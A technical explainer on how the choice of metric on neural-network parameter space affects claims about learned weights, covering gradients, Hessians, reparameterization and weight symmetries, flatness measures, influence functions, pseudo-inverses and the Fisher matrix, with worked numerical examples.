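# How the choice of parameter-space geometry shapes claims about what neural networks learned

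## What is a geometry on parameter space, and which claims rest on one?

In machine learning, a geometry on parameter space is a rule for measuring lengths and angles in the space of possible settings of a neural network's weights. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output for a given input. A network with $n$ weights corresponds to a point in $n$-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each weight. Training begins with random weights and moves this point a little at a time to lower the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples.

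*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that studies weight space itself and treats trained weights as data to compare, search and generate. A narrower body of research examines a single trained network's weights for evidence of what it learned. That research relies on terms like "small", "nearest", "orthogonal" and "most important direction", which have no meaning in weight space until someone chooses a way to measure it.

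### Two rulers for two weights

A *metric* is a symmetric, positive-definite matrix $G$ that gives any small change $d$ of the weights a squared length $d^\top G d$. Positive-definite means that every nonzero change has a positive length. The metric also defines angles, and two changes $d$ and $e$ are at right angles when $d^\top G e = 0$. In the *Euclidean metric*, $G$ is the identity matrix, so every weight counts equally in whatever units the software stores it. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) points out that people mostly choose this metric without writing it down. Readers forget that a metric was chosen because multiplying by the identity changes nothing, so $G$ drops out of the formulas.

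Take a model with two weights, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, whose inputs vary independently around zero, $x_1$ with a typical size of 1 and $x_2$ with a typical size of 10. Change A adds 3 to $w_1$, and change B adds 1 to $w_2$. A is three times as long as B in Euclidean distance, so B leads to the nearer network. But B changes the output by about 10 on a typical input, while A changes it by only about 3. If we instead measure a weight change $(d_1, d_2)$ by how much it typically changes the output, its squared length is $d_1^2 + 100\,d_2^2$. This corresponds to the metric $G = \mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$, under which A leads to the nearer network.

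The disagreement has practical consequences when someone looks for the smallest weight change that produces a desired output, because the answer depends on the metric. Suppose the output on the input $(1, 1)$ should increase by 1. Any change with $d_1 + d_2 = 1$ achieves this. The shortest such change is $(0.5, 0.5)$ in the Euclidean metric and roughly $(0.99, 0.01)$ under $\mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$. The Euclidean solution changes the output on typical inputs by about 5, and the other changes it by about 1.

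In Chapter 3 of lecture notes on neural network training, Grosse (2021) gives two reasons to distrust Euclidean distance between weights. It depends on an arbitrary choice of parameterization, and it ignores that some directions in weight space affect the predictions far more than others. As in the example, Grosse starts from a meaningful distance between networks, such as the average difference in their outputs, and takes $G$ from its second-order approximation. Unlike the Euclidean metric, which needs no data, this $G$ depends on the inputs. The 100 in the matrix came from an assumption about which inputs are typical, and other inputs would give a different number.

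### A gradient is not yet a direction

The *gradient* of a quantity lists its rates of change, one per weight. In the two-weight model, the output on the input $(1, 1)$ has gradient $(1, 1)$, meaning that it changes by one unit per unit of $w_1$ and one per unit of $w_2$. The gradient turns any proposed change $d$ in the weights into a predicted change in the output, here $d_1 + d_2$. Mathematicians call the gradient a *covector* and use the word vector for the change $d$ itself. Computing the predicted change requires no metric.

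Getting a direction of steepest increase from a gradient requires a geometry, because that direction is the change *of a given length* that raises the output most. It is proportional to $G^{-1}$ times the gradient, where $G$ is the metric. For the gradient $(1, 1)$, the Euclidean metric gives $(1, 1)$ again, which is why the gradient and the direction are easy to confuse. The metric $\mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$ gives $(1, 0.01)$, which is almost entirely along the first weight.

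The size of a gradient descent step depends on the units used to record the data. Grosse considers a regression that predicts an amount of money from a time in minutes and a length in feet. The weight on time is in dollars per minute, but the matching entry of the gradient is in minutes per dollar. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights, so it mixes incompatible quantities, which Grosse calls a type error, in the programmer's sense. Suppose the derivative for the time weight is 2 and the learning rate (the multiplier on each step) is 0.01. The weight then moves by 0.02 dollars per minute. If time is recorded in seconds instead, the weight must shrink by a factor of 60 to keep the predictions the same, and its derivative grows by a factor of 60, to 120. The step becomes 1.2 dollars per second, or 72 dollars per minute, which is 3,600 times as large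 even though the model and data are the same.

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, raise the same objection and argue that the gradient must pass through an explicit map back to weight space before being subtracted from the weights. They also allow measures of size that no matrix $G$ can express. For instance, if the size of a change is its largest single entry, the steepest step keeps only the signs of the gradient. A gradient of $(3, 1)$ then gives equal steps in both weights, whereas the Euclidean metric would keep the ratio of three to one.

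Plain gradient descent still works on a great many networks. Training quickly tests an optimizer's implicit metric by showing whether the loss falls, but a claim about what the weights mean has no such built-in test, so a poor choice of metric can go unnoticed for much longer.

### The Hessian

The gradient gives the slope of the loss $L$, and the *Hessian* describes how that slope changes from place to place. It is the matrix of second derivatives,

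$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

At a minimum, the gradient is zero, and a small change $d$ in the parameters raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H d$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Apart from the half, this is the formula for a squared length. So if the loss curves upward in every direction, the Hessian is itself a metric, and the length of a change reflects how much it raises the training loss. In the two-weight model, with half the mean squared error as the loss, $H$ is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$, the same matrix as the metric for typical output change. Away from a minimum, the geometric version of the Hessian has a correction term that depends on the metric, as Kristiadi and colleagues explain, and the matrix of second derivatives omits that term.

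For real networks, the Hessian is often too expensive to compute, and it may not be positive-definite. Practitioners usually substitute a related matrix, either the Fisher matrix or the Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), often in the compressed forms K-FAC and EKFAC. Before inverting the matrix, they commonly add *damping*, a multiple of the identity, which is numerically convenient but also reintroduces some of the Euclidean metric.

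### Reparameterization and weight symmetry

Two different situations fit the description "the same network with different weights", and they cause different trouble.

A *reparameterization* describes the same set of networks with different numbers, through a smooth map that one can invert. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, proposed a popular one. They replaced the weight vector $w$ of each neuron with a number $g$ for its length and a vector $v$ for its direction:

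$$w = \frac{g}{\lVert v \rVert}\,v.$$

Weight normalization describes a neuron's weights by their length and direction, so the weights $(3, 4)$ become length 5 and direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The neuron can still compute the same functions, but the distances between weight settings change. With two weights, the direction is an angle, and turning it by 0.1 radians moves the weights by about 0.5 when the length is 5, but by only 0.05 when the length is 0.5. Gradient descent on length and angle therefore takes a different route through the same networks, which is the purpose of the method. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Salimans and Kingma's network trained faster with weight normalization and finished at almost the same test error, 8.46% against 8.43% without it. Kristiadi and colleagues interpret methods of this sort as unacknowledged changes of metric.

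(Strictly, the formula above isn't one-to-one, since $v = (3, 4)$ and $v = (6, 8)$ give the same $w$. A vector of $k$ weights has become $k + 1$ numbers. Kristiadi and colleagues avoid this by requiring the direction to have length one and by leaving out the all-zero vector.)

A *weight symmetry* is a change of weights within a single parameter space that leaves the network's function exactly as it was. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, gives the example of permutation, where swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the outputs. Another symmetry comes from the ReLU, a very common unit that passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weights coming into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights going out by 10 also leaves the outputs the same, because the two changes cancel.

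Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, use the two-weight model $f(x) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$. It computes the same function at $(a, c)$ and $(\alpha a, c/\alpha)$ for any positive $\alpha$. The points $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ therefore give the same output on every input, but they are about 9 apart in the Euclidean metric. The point $(1, 0)$ is only 1 away from $(1, 1)$, but its output is always zero.

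In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this scaling to challenge the popular hypothesis that networks generalize better when training ends in a flat part of the loss. The rescaling changes both the gradient and the Hessian. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, they proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled to make its largest curvature arbitrarily large. The rescaled network makes identical predictions, so it generalizes exactly as well. Raw curvature therefore can't explain generalization on its own, though flatness and generalization may still be connected among the networks that training actually finds.

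Pal and Rai make the general point that if a quantity changes while the function stays fixed, it describes the particular weights and not the learned function. They apply this to a method that estimates a network's uncertainty from the curvature around its weights. Part of the method fits a number that sets how strongly to prefer small weights. With the data term in their formula set to 1, that number is 0.41 at $(1, 1)$ and 0.01 at $(10, 0.1)$, and the uncertainty estimates change with it, even though the predictions are the same at both points.

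Reparameterization leaves lengths and angles unchanged if the metric is transformed along with the weights by fixed rules. This doesn't solve the Euclidean metric's problem with symmetries, because $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ are two points in the same space, measured with the same metric. Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave that problem aside. Symmetries also explain part of the trouble with the Hessian. The loss is constant along the curve that joins $(1, 1)$ to $(10, 0.1)$, so at a minimum of the loss the curvature in that direction is zero. The Hessian then gives zero length to a nonzero change in the weights, so it isn't a metric.

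### Three kinds of claim

**Which training examples shaped a behavior.** Influence functions, in the classical form that *The Loss Kernel* (2025) sets out, measure how some property of a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) writes this as a reweighted training problem: minimize the average loss over $N$ examples plus $\epsilon/N$ times the loss on example $z$, where $\epsilon = -1$ removes the example. The gradient has to be zero at the new minimum too, so to first order the weights shift by $-\tfrac{\epsilon}{N} H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Multiplying by the gradient of a query $m$, the behavior under study, gives the predicted effect of removal:

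$$\Delta m \approx \tfrac{1}{N}\,\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

The metric determines the matrix between the two gradients. Suppose the query has gradient $(1, 1)$ and two training examples have gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$. With the identity matrix, the examples score 2 and 10. With the inverse of $\mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$, they score 2 and 0.1, so the ranking flips (both pairs leave out the common factor $1/N$). In a model this simple, the Hessian is the right choice because the resulting scores predict the effect of retraining. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that deep learning is harder because the derivative runs through all of training and has no closed form, so scalable methods must approximate it.

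Knowledge editing aims to change a language model's answer to one question, such as where a landmark stands, without disturbing its other answers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) counts it among the methods that work directly on parameters. Many weight changes would produce the new answer, and a method that picks the smallest one relies on a metric, which determines what that choice protects. In the earlier example, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.99, 0.01)$ raised the same output but caused very different amounts of disruption elsewhere. Methods for removing knowledge can depend on a metric in the same way. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) derives the steepest step for any measure of size, then adopts a measure based on how much a weight matrix can magnify its input, and that choice determines the direction of the update.

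**Which weight directions form a mechanism.** A mechanism here is a part of the network that does one identifiable job. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that the parameters are a single vector with no obvious division into parts. A metric can supply a division, because it determines which directions are at right angles and which are large. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, does this with Euclidean lengths. In a language model with 7 billion weights, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) compared it with directions ranked by K-FAC curvature. The higher a band of directions ranked by curvature, the more strongly it responded to ordinary text relative to memorized text. Singular values separated the two kinds of text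 in a few places, but without that consistent order. Bushnaq and colleagues instead look for parts that add up to the original weights and judge them largely by how the output changes when some are missing, so they measure much of this on the outputs rather than the weights.

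## Which quantities stay the same when a network's parameters are rewritten?

A reparameterization replaces a network's weights with different numbers without changing any of its predictions. This provides an easy check on any quantity computed from the weights. If the quantity changes when it is recomputed from the new weights, it depends partly on the choice of parameterization.

### The transformation rules

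Let $\theta$ be the original weights and $\psi$ the new ones. The *Jacobian* $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial \psi_i/\partial \theta_j$, which converts small changes in the old weights into small changes in the new ones. Kristiadi and colleagues set out how four kinds of object change:

- A function, such as the loss, has the same value at $\psi$ as at the $\theta$ it came from.
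- A vector, such as a small weight change $d$, becomes $Jd$.
- A covector, such as a gradient $g$, becomes $J^{-\top}g$, where $J^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse of $J$.
- A metric $G$ becomes $J^{-\top}GJ^{-1}$.

Suppose a network has one weight, $\theta$, and we rewrite it as $\psi = 10\theta$. A change of 0.3 in $\theta$ is a change of 3 in $\psi$, and if the output's slope is 2 per unit of $\theta$, it is 0.2 per unit of $\psi$. The predicted change in the output is the slope times the change in the weight, which is 0.6 either way. The metric $G = 1$ for $\theta$ becomes 0.01 for $\psi$, so the squared length of the change is also 0.09 in both.

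At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian $H$ follows the same rule as a metric. That settles what happens to an influence score built from a training example's gradient $g$ and a query gradient $q$:

$$(J^{-\top}g)^\top\,(J^{-\top}HJ^{-1})^{-1}\,(J^{-\top}q) = g^\top J^{-1}\,JH^{-1}J^\top\,J^{-\top}q = g^\top H^{-1}q.$$

The factors of $J$ cancel, so the score stays the same. Without the Hessian, the rewritten score is $g^\top J^{-1}J^{-\top}q$, which equals $g^\top q$ for every pair of gradients only if $J$ is a rotation or a reflection.

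The Hessian's eigenvalues and determinant, which are often used to summarize how sharply the loss curves, also change. Rewriting the weights divides the determinant by $(\det J)^2$, which can be very large in high dimensions. Kristiadi and colleagues give the example of tripling every weight when the loss is the sum of the squared weights. With ten weights, the determinant falls from 1,024 to about 0.0000003.

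The determinant also enters the Laplace marginal likelihood, a score for choosing between models. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a small network on 150 points from a noisy sine wave and got a log score of −212.7. When they rewrote the same network with weight normalization and recomputed the score naively, they got −227.1, although the term measuring the network's fit was −143.4 both times. They attribute the difference to the determinant and to the extra parameters that weight normalization introduces.

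### One query and two training examples

Suppose a query has gradient $(1, 1)$, training example A has gradient $(2, 0)$, training example B has gradient $(0, 1)$, and the Hessian is $H = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 1)$. Replacing the first weight with $\psi_1 = 10\theta_1$ and keeping the second unchanged divides the first entry of each gradient by 10 and the first entry of the Hessian by 100. The query gradient becomes $(0.1, 1)$, A becomes $(0.2, 0)$, B stays at $(0, 1)$, and the Hessian becomes $\mathrm{diag}(0.005, 1)$. The scores below omit the common factor $1/N$.

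| Score | A and B, original weights | A and B, after $\psi_1 = 10\theta_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 2 and 1 | 0.02 and 1 |
| Cosine of the two gradients | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.10 and 1.00 |
| Inverse Hessian | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Inverse Hessian, damping of 1 | 1.33 and 0.5 | 0.02 and 0.5 |

Measured by gradient similarity, A had twice B's influence before the parameters were rewritten and has one-fiftieth of B's influence afterward. The data, the predictions and the result of retraining are unchanged. Scaling the gradients to unit length first doesn't solve the problem, because A and B then have equal influence before the rewrite, but B has ten times A's influence after it.

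The damped row is more worrying, because people often treat damping as a numerical detail. Damping adds a multiple of the identity that stays the same when the units of the weights change. In the original units, a damping of 1 is twice the curvature of the first weight. In the new units, it is 200 times the weight's curvature in those units, so the score is close to plain gradient similarity for A.

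The Hessian's eigenvalues go from 0.5 and 1 to 0.005 and 1. With $\psi_1 = \theta_1/10$ instead, they would be 50 and 1, and the first weight would switch from the flatter direction to the sharper one. The ranking of curvature directions therefore depends on the parameterization, which matters to anyone who uses that ranking to divide a model into parts.

### The Hessian away from a minimum

Rescaling multiplies each weight by a constant, and under maps like that the Hessian follows the metric's rule everywhere. Under a curved map, there is generally an extra term. Differentiating the loss twice with respect to $\psi$ gives

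$$\nabla^2_\psi L = J^{-\top}HJ^{-1} + \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k}\,\nabla^2_\psi\theta_k.$$

The sum multiplies the gradient of the loss by the second derivatives of the map, so it is zero wherever either of them is zero.

The extra term can change the sign of an influence score. For example, suppose a model has a single positive weight $\theta$, its output is $\theta$, and it has one training example with target 1. The loss is $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$, and the Hessian is 1 everywhere. If we describe the weight by its logarithm, $\psi = \log\theta$, the second derivative of the loss becomes $2\theta^2 - \theta$, whereas the metric's transformation rule would give $\theta^2$. The two agree at the minimum, $\theta = 1$. If training stops early, at $\theta = 0.25$, and someone applies the influence formula anyway, the example's score for its effect on the output is −0.75 with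 the original weight and +0.375 with the logarithm.

With the Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), the score is −0.75 in both descriptions. The GGN uses only first derivatives of the network, together with the curvature of the loss in the outputs, and the chain rule gives each first derivative exactly one factor of $J^{-1}$. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, proves the rule for every matrix of the form

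$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_f^\top A\,J_f\right],$$

where $J_f$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, $A$ is an invertible matrix on the outputs, and the average runs over any data distribution. The GGN and the Fisher matrix both have this form.

The geometric version of the Hessian, with its correction term, also follows the rule at every point, but standard automatic differentiation software omits that term.

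Even a matrix that transforms perfectly between two parameterizations guarantees matching updates only for very small steps. Martens notes that finite updates match only approximately unless the map between the parameterizations is affine. In the one-weight model at $\theta = 1$, a step of 0.5 leads to $\theta = 1.5$. The corresponding step in $\log\theta$ is also 0.5, but it leads to $\theta \approx 1.65$. This mismatch doesn't affect influence scores, which are first-order predictions, but it does affect edits to the weights, which are finite steps.

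### Sharp minima and flat minima

Dinh and colleagues challenged the flatness hypothesis and examined several definitions of flatness developed since Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's work in the 1990s.

One definition of a minimum's flatness is the volume of the connected region around it where the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum whose layers are nonzero, because the region extends infinitely far along the scaling symmetry. All such minima are equally flat under this definition, so it can't distinguish good ones from bad ones.

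Definitions based on the Hessian fail for the opposite reason, since they give different values to networks that compute the same function. In the model $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)$, with a single training input of 1 and a target of 1, the Hessian's trace is 2 at $(a, c) = (1, 1)$ and about 100 at $(10, 0.1)$, although both compute the same function. The highest loss within a fixed Euclidean distance of the minimum can also differ between such networks. The nearest network that always outputs zero is 1 away from $(1, 1)$ but only 0.1 away from $(0.1, 10)$, which again computes the same function.

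These examples all use weight symmetries. Dinh and colleagues then allowed arbitrary invertible rewritings of the parameters, and showed that such a rewriting can make a chosen minimum much flatter or sharper than the others. They concluded that flatness has no bearing on generalization until someone specifies the parameterization. They gave the same warning about measures of a network's sensitivity to its inputs, because rescaling the inputs changes those measures too.

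Kristiadi and colleagues measured the effect on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) had a Hessian trace of about 1,532. One trained with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, had a trace of about 1,930. The SGD network also had the smaller gap between training and test accuracy, 5.2 points against 7.2, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. But rewriting the SGD network's parameters as half the original weights raises its trace to 6,144, and rewriting them as double lowers it to 384, while the accuracy gap stays at 5.2 points. Anyone who claims that sharpness correlates with generalization therefore needs a reason for using one of these three traces rather than the others.

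In *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) proposed an early fix, which was to multiply a layer's curvature by the squared length of its weights. (Their "reparameterization" is what this report calls a weight symmetry.) Scaling one layer up by 10 and another down by 10 divides the first layer's curvature by 100 and multiplies its squared length by 100, so the product doesn't change. They trained a small image classifier in 16 setups, nine times each, and found a correlation of 0.91 between one version of the measure and the generalization error. They then rescaled the layers by random factors between 5 and 25. This didn't change their measure, but the plain Hessian measures then correlated only very weakly with the generalization error.

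The correction works only for the changes it was designed to handle. Rescaling a single neuron, rather than a whole layer, can still change the product, and Petzka and colleagues define a separate measure for that case. The product also depends on measuring the weights from zero. If someone adds a constant to every weight and adjusts the network's formula to match, the curvature stays the same but the squared length changes, and so the product changes too.

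In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) removes the symmetries before measuring flatness. Weight settings that a symmetry connects become a single point in a new space, called a quotient, and flatness is the trace of the Hessian there. Miyagawa proves that if SGD with batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$ is stable near a solution that fits the training data exactly, this flatness measure is at most $2B/\eta$. In a test on a ten-neuron network, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate satisfied the bound.

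Removing the symmetries eliminates one source of arbitrary numbers, but it doesn't determine how to measure lengths on the quotient. Miyagawa's theory assumes "a fixed Riemannian metric" for this and doesn't derive it. The trace depends on this metric, and so does the learning rate in the bound, because the metric defines the gradient that each step follows.

### Every metric can be invariant

The general remedy for reparameterizations is almost an anticlimax: rewrite the metric along with the weights, even if it is only the identity.

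In the example with A and B, the Euclidean metric in $\theta$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(0.01, 1)$ in $\psi$. Gradient similarity is $g^\top G^{-1}q$ with $G$ equal to the identity. Replacing the identity with the rewritten metric gives A a score of $0.2 \times 0.1 / 0.01 = 2$, as before. Damping with $\mathrm{diag}(0.01, 1)$ instead of the identity also restores the scores of 1.33 and 0.5. To measure sharpness, one replaces $H$ with $G^{-1}H$, which becomes $J(G^{-1}H)J^{-1}$ when the parameters are rewritten and so keeps its trace, determinant and eigenvalues. The SGD network's trace is then about 1,532 however one writes its weights.

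Suppose that someone else started with the coordinates $\psi$ and assumed the Euclidean metric there. They would compute a gradient similarity of 0.02 for A and 1 for B. In $\theta$, their metric becomes $\mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, and the similarities are still 0.02 and 1. Both people's similarities are now invariant under the change of coordinates, but one person ranks A first and the other ranks B first.

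So we can't use invariance to choose a metric. Checking for it can catch a calculation that changes the units of the weights without converting the metric to match, but every metric is invariant when converted correctly. Kristiadi and colleagues draw this conclusion about the Fisher matrix, which people often recommend for its invariance. Its advantage over the Euclidean metric is convenience, because ordinary differentiation software transforms it correctly by default. The whole family in Martens's proof shares that convenience, including versions with other data distributions and other matrices $A$.

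Much of this convenience disappears in practice. The diagonal of such a matrix, kept on its own, transforms automatically only when the rewriting treats each weight separately. Kronecker approximations such as K-FAC also transform automatically under fewer rewritings than the full matrix does, and damping disrupts this behavior further.

### What else could select a metric?

Sometimes the question determines which geometry to use. Predicting the effect of retraining to a new minimum requires the inverse Hessian, and the score is invariant because that effect does not depend on the parameters' units.

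To measure how much a network's behavior changes, one can define the metric from its outputs, as in Grosse's construction. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) sum the squared changes in output over the training data, which gives the GGN as the metric. This still requires choosing which inputs to include and how to compare two outputs.

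The optimizer can also supply the metric. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that gradient descent implies the Euclidean metric and Adam implies one built from the gradients' second moments. When they measured each network's sharpness with its own optimizer's metric, Adam's minima were much sharper than SGD's, and this result no longer depended on the coordinates. But the comparison uses a different metric for each network, so I think it describes curvature relative to each optimizer's steps. That is useful for studying training but less obviously relevant to what the networks learned.

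There is also a reasonable objection that nobody trained the network in $\psi$. Someone drew the initial values of its stored weights from a particular distribution, penalized large weights with weight decay, and ran an optimizer with a particular learning rate. Doing the same things to $\psi$ would probably have produced a different network. On this view, a claim about the actual network need not survive a change of parameters that played no part in training it.

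The objection is right that units matter during training. Kristiadi and colleagues discuss two common ways of setting up very wide networks that look like rescalings of each other but behave differently as the width grows. They argue that the two setups also differ in the network's formula and in the distribution of its initial weights, so they aren't reparameterizations of each other. Weight decay can also break the scaling symmetry. The settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ of the ReLU model give the same outputs, but the squared weights sum to 2 in the first and about 100 in the second, so weight decay penalizes the second much more.

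However, the training history may not support using the Euclidean metric. Ordinary weight decay supports it, since it penalizes all weights equally, but Adam doesn't. Initialization often doesn't either, because a common method makes the initial weights smaller in wider layers. With 4,096 inputs to a neuron, the typical initial weight under this method is 1/64, or about 0.016. A change of 0.01 is large compared with that but tiny in a layer whose weights start near 1, so a metric scaled by initialization would weight the two layers very differently.

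The objection also supports some claims better than others. A claim about how training moved the weights can reasonably use the optimizer's metric. That metric is less relevant to a claim about what the finished network computes, since another training run could have reached the same function with a different parameterization. It seems fair to require that the complete claim, including its metric, stay true when the parameters are rewritten. "A has twice the influence of B" doesn't meet this requirement if it rests on gradient similarity, but it can be restated as "A has twice the gradient similarity of B in the Euclidean metric of the stored weights," which does. The author would still have to explain why that metric matters.

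### When the curvature matrix has no inverse

All of this assumed that $H^{-1}$ exists, but a neural network's Hessian can be singular, meaning that it has no inverse. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a damped Hessian in practice. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) proves that if the Hessian is non-singular, each small reweighting of the data has exactly one nearby weight setting that keeps the gradient at its final value. If the Hessian is singular, there may be a whole line of such settings, in which case there is no single weight shift for the influence formula to describe.

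Singular matrices are normal in networks with more weights than training outputs. A network with a million weights, trained on 50,000 examples with ten outputs each, has a generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) with at most 500,000 independent directions of nonzero curvature. The weights can move in at least 500,000 independent directions without changing any training output to first order.

The usual substitute for the inverse is the *pseudo-inverse*, which inverts the matrix where there is curvature and returns zero elsewhere. Of all the steps that do equally well, it selects the one with the shortest Euclidean length, so the step again depends on the Euclidean metric. Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022) give an example in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* where the output depends only on the sum of two weights. The pseudo-inverse gives the step $(3,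 3)$. When they rescale one weight by a factor of 2, recompute the step and convert it back to the original coordinates, they get $(4.8, 1.2)$. Both steps add 6 to the sum, so they have the same effect on the model.

Van Oostrum and colleagues argue that the disagreement is harmless because only the effect on the model matters. That argument is convincing for training, but an influence score can involve a query on which the two steps differ.

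If the linear model $y = \theta_1x_1 + \theta_2x_2$ is trained only on inputs equal to $(1, 1)$, its Hessian has 1 in every entry. With a training gradient of $(1, 1)$, the pseudo-inverse score for a query on the input $(1, 1)$ is 1, and it stays at 1 under any rescaling of the weights. For a query on $(1, 0)$, the score is 0.5. Replacing $\theta_1$ with $\psi_1 = 10\theta_1$ lowers that score to 0.01, and replacing it with $\psi_1 = \theta_1/10$ raises it to 0.99. The training data determine only the sum of the weights, so the score for a query that depends on $\theta_1$ alone also depends on the choice of metric.

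In general, the pseudo-inverse score does not depend on the metric if the query gradient lies in the span of the training gradients, meaning that it is a weighted sum of the gradients of the training outputs. If part of the query gradient lies outside that span, the score can depend on the metric. Exact weight symmetries don't cause this problem, because moving along them changes no output, including the query's. The problem comes from directions that change the query's output but not the training outputs, which plausibly arise when the query input is unfamiliar.

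The appeal to training history is strongest here, because the optimizer determines how a shift is split between the parameters when the data do not. Gradient descent on $\theta$ in the linear model can move only along $(1, 1)$, so retraining from the current weights would split any shift equally, and the score of 0.5 would be correct. Gradient descent on $\psi$ would split the shift differently, and the rescaled score would then be correct.

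Damping gives every direction some curvature, but doesn't remove the dependence on units. It can also produce very different scores from the pseudo-inverse. Suppose a new training example has gradient $(1, -1)$, which lies outside the span. For the query on $(1, 0)$, the pseudo-inverse score is 0, while the score with a damping of 0.01 is 100.

Roy and colleagues studied a method that draws random weight settings around a trained network, spreading them widely where the curvature is low. In directions where the GGN has no curvature, the only limit on the spread is a multiple of the identity, which comes from a prior that favors small weights. Moving along these directions leaves the training outputs unchanged only to first order, so large moves produce networks that fit the training data badly. The problem shrank as they added training data, which leaves fewer directions without curvature.

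## What are the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices, and what do K-FAC and EKFAC keep of them?

A classifier or language model gives a probability to every possible answer, so we can measure a weight change by how far it moves those probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $p'$, it is the average of $\log p(y) - \log p'(y)$ over outcomes $y$ sampled from $p$, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. For small weight changes, the KL divergence is approximately a squared length, and the Fisher matrix is the matrix that defines this length.

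### The Fisher matrix

Fix an input $x$, and let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$. If the weights move by $d$, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+d}) = -d^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log p_\theta(y)] \;-\; \tfrac12\, d^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2\log p_\theta(y)]\,d \;+\; \dots$$

with $y$ sampled from $p_\theta$. The first term is zero. Averaging $\nabla\log p_\theta$ over the model's own answers gives the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. The second term is therefore the leading one, and the same trick with second derivatives gives two expressions for its matrix:

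$$F = -\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2\log p_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)^\top\right].$$

The last step is to average $F$ over inputs. The second expression needs only first derivatives of the network, and the squared length it gives any change is never negative.

For a model with one weight $w$ that answers "yes" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$, the Fisher matrix is the single number $p(1-p)$. A change of 0.2 in $w$ has the same Euclidean length at every $w$, but its effect on the model's output distribution varies. At $w = 0$, the Fisher matrix is 0.25, and the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is about 0.005. At $w = 4$, where the model is 98% sure, the Fisher matrix is 0.018 and the KL divergence is only about 0.00035.

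The steepest direction under this metric, $F^{-1}$ times the gradient of the loss, is the *natural gradient*, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998.

### What Chentsov's theorem settles

KL divergence is one of many ways to compare distributions, and a theorem by Nikolai Chentsov gives a reason to prefer the metric that comes from it. If a change adds $u_a$ to the probability of each outcome $a$, its squared length in this metric is

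$$\sum_a \frac{u_a^2}{p_a}.$$

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) states the theorem that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric on distributions over finitely many outcomes that stays the same under every "congruent Markov embedding". Such an embedding splits outcomes into finer ones with fixed probabilities that don't depend on the model.

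Suppose a coin has probabilities $(0.5, 0.5)$ and a change moves them by $(0.1, -0.1)$. The Fisher squared length of the change is $0.01/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 0.04$. Now suppose we also flip a second, fair coin whenever the first lands heads, and record "heads-red" or "heads-blue". The probabilities become $(0.25, 0.25, 0.5)$ and the change becomes $(0.05, 0.05, -0.1)$. Its Fisher squared length is still 0.04, whereas its Euclidean squared length falls from 0.02 to 0.015. The second flip gives no information about the first coin's probabilities, so it arguably shouldn't affect a measure of how much they have changed.

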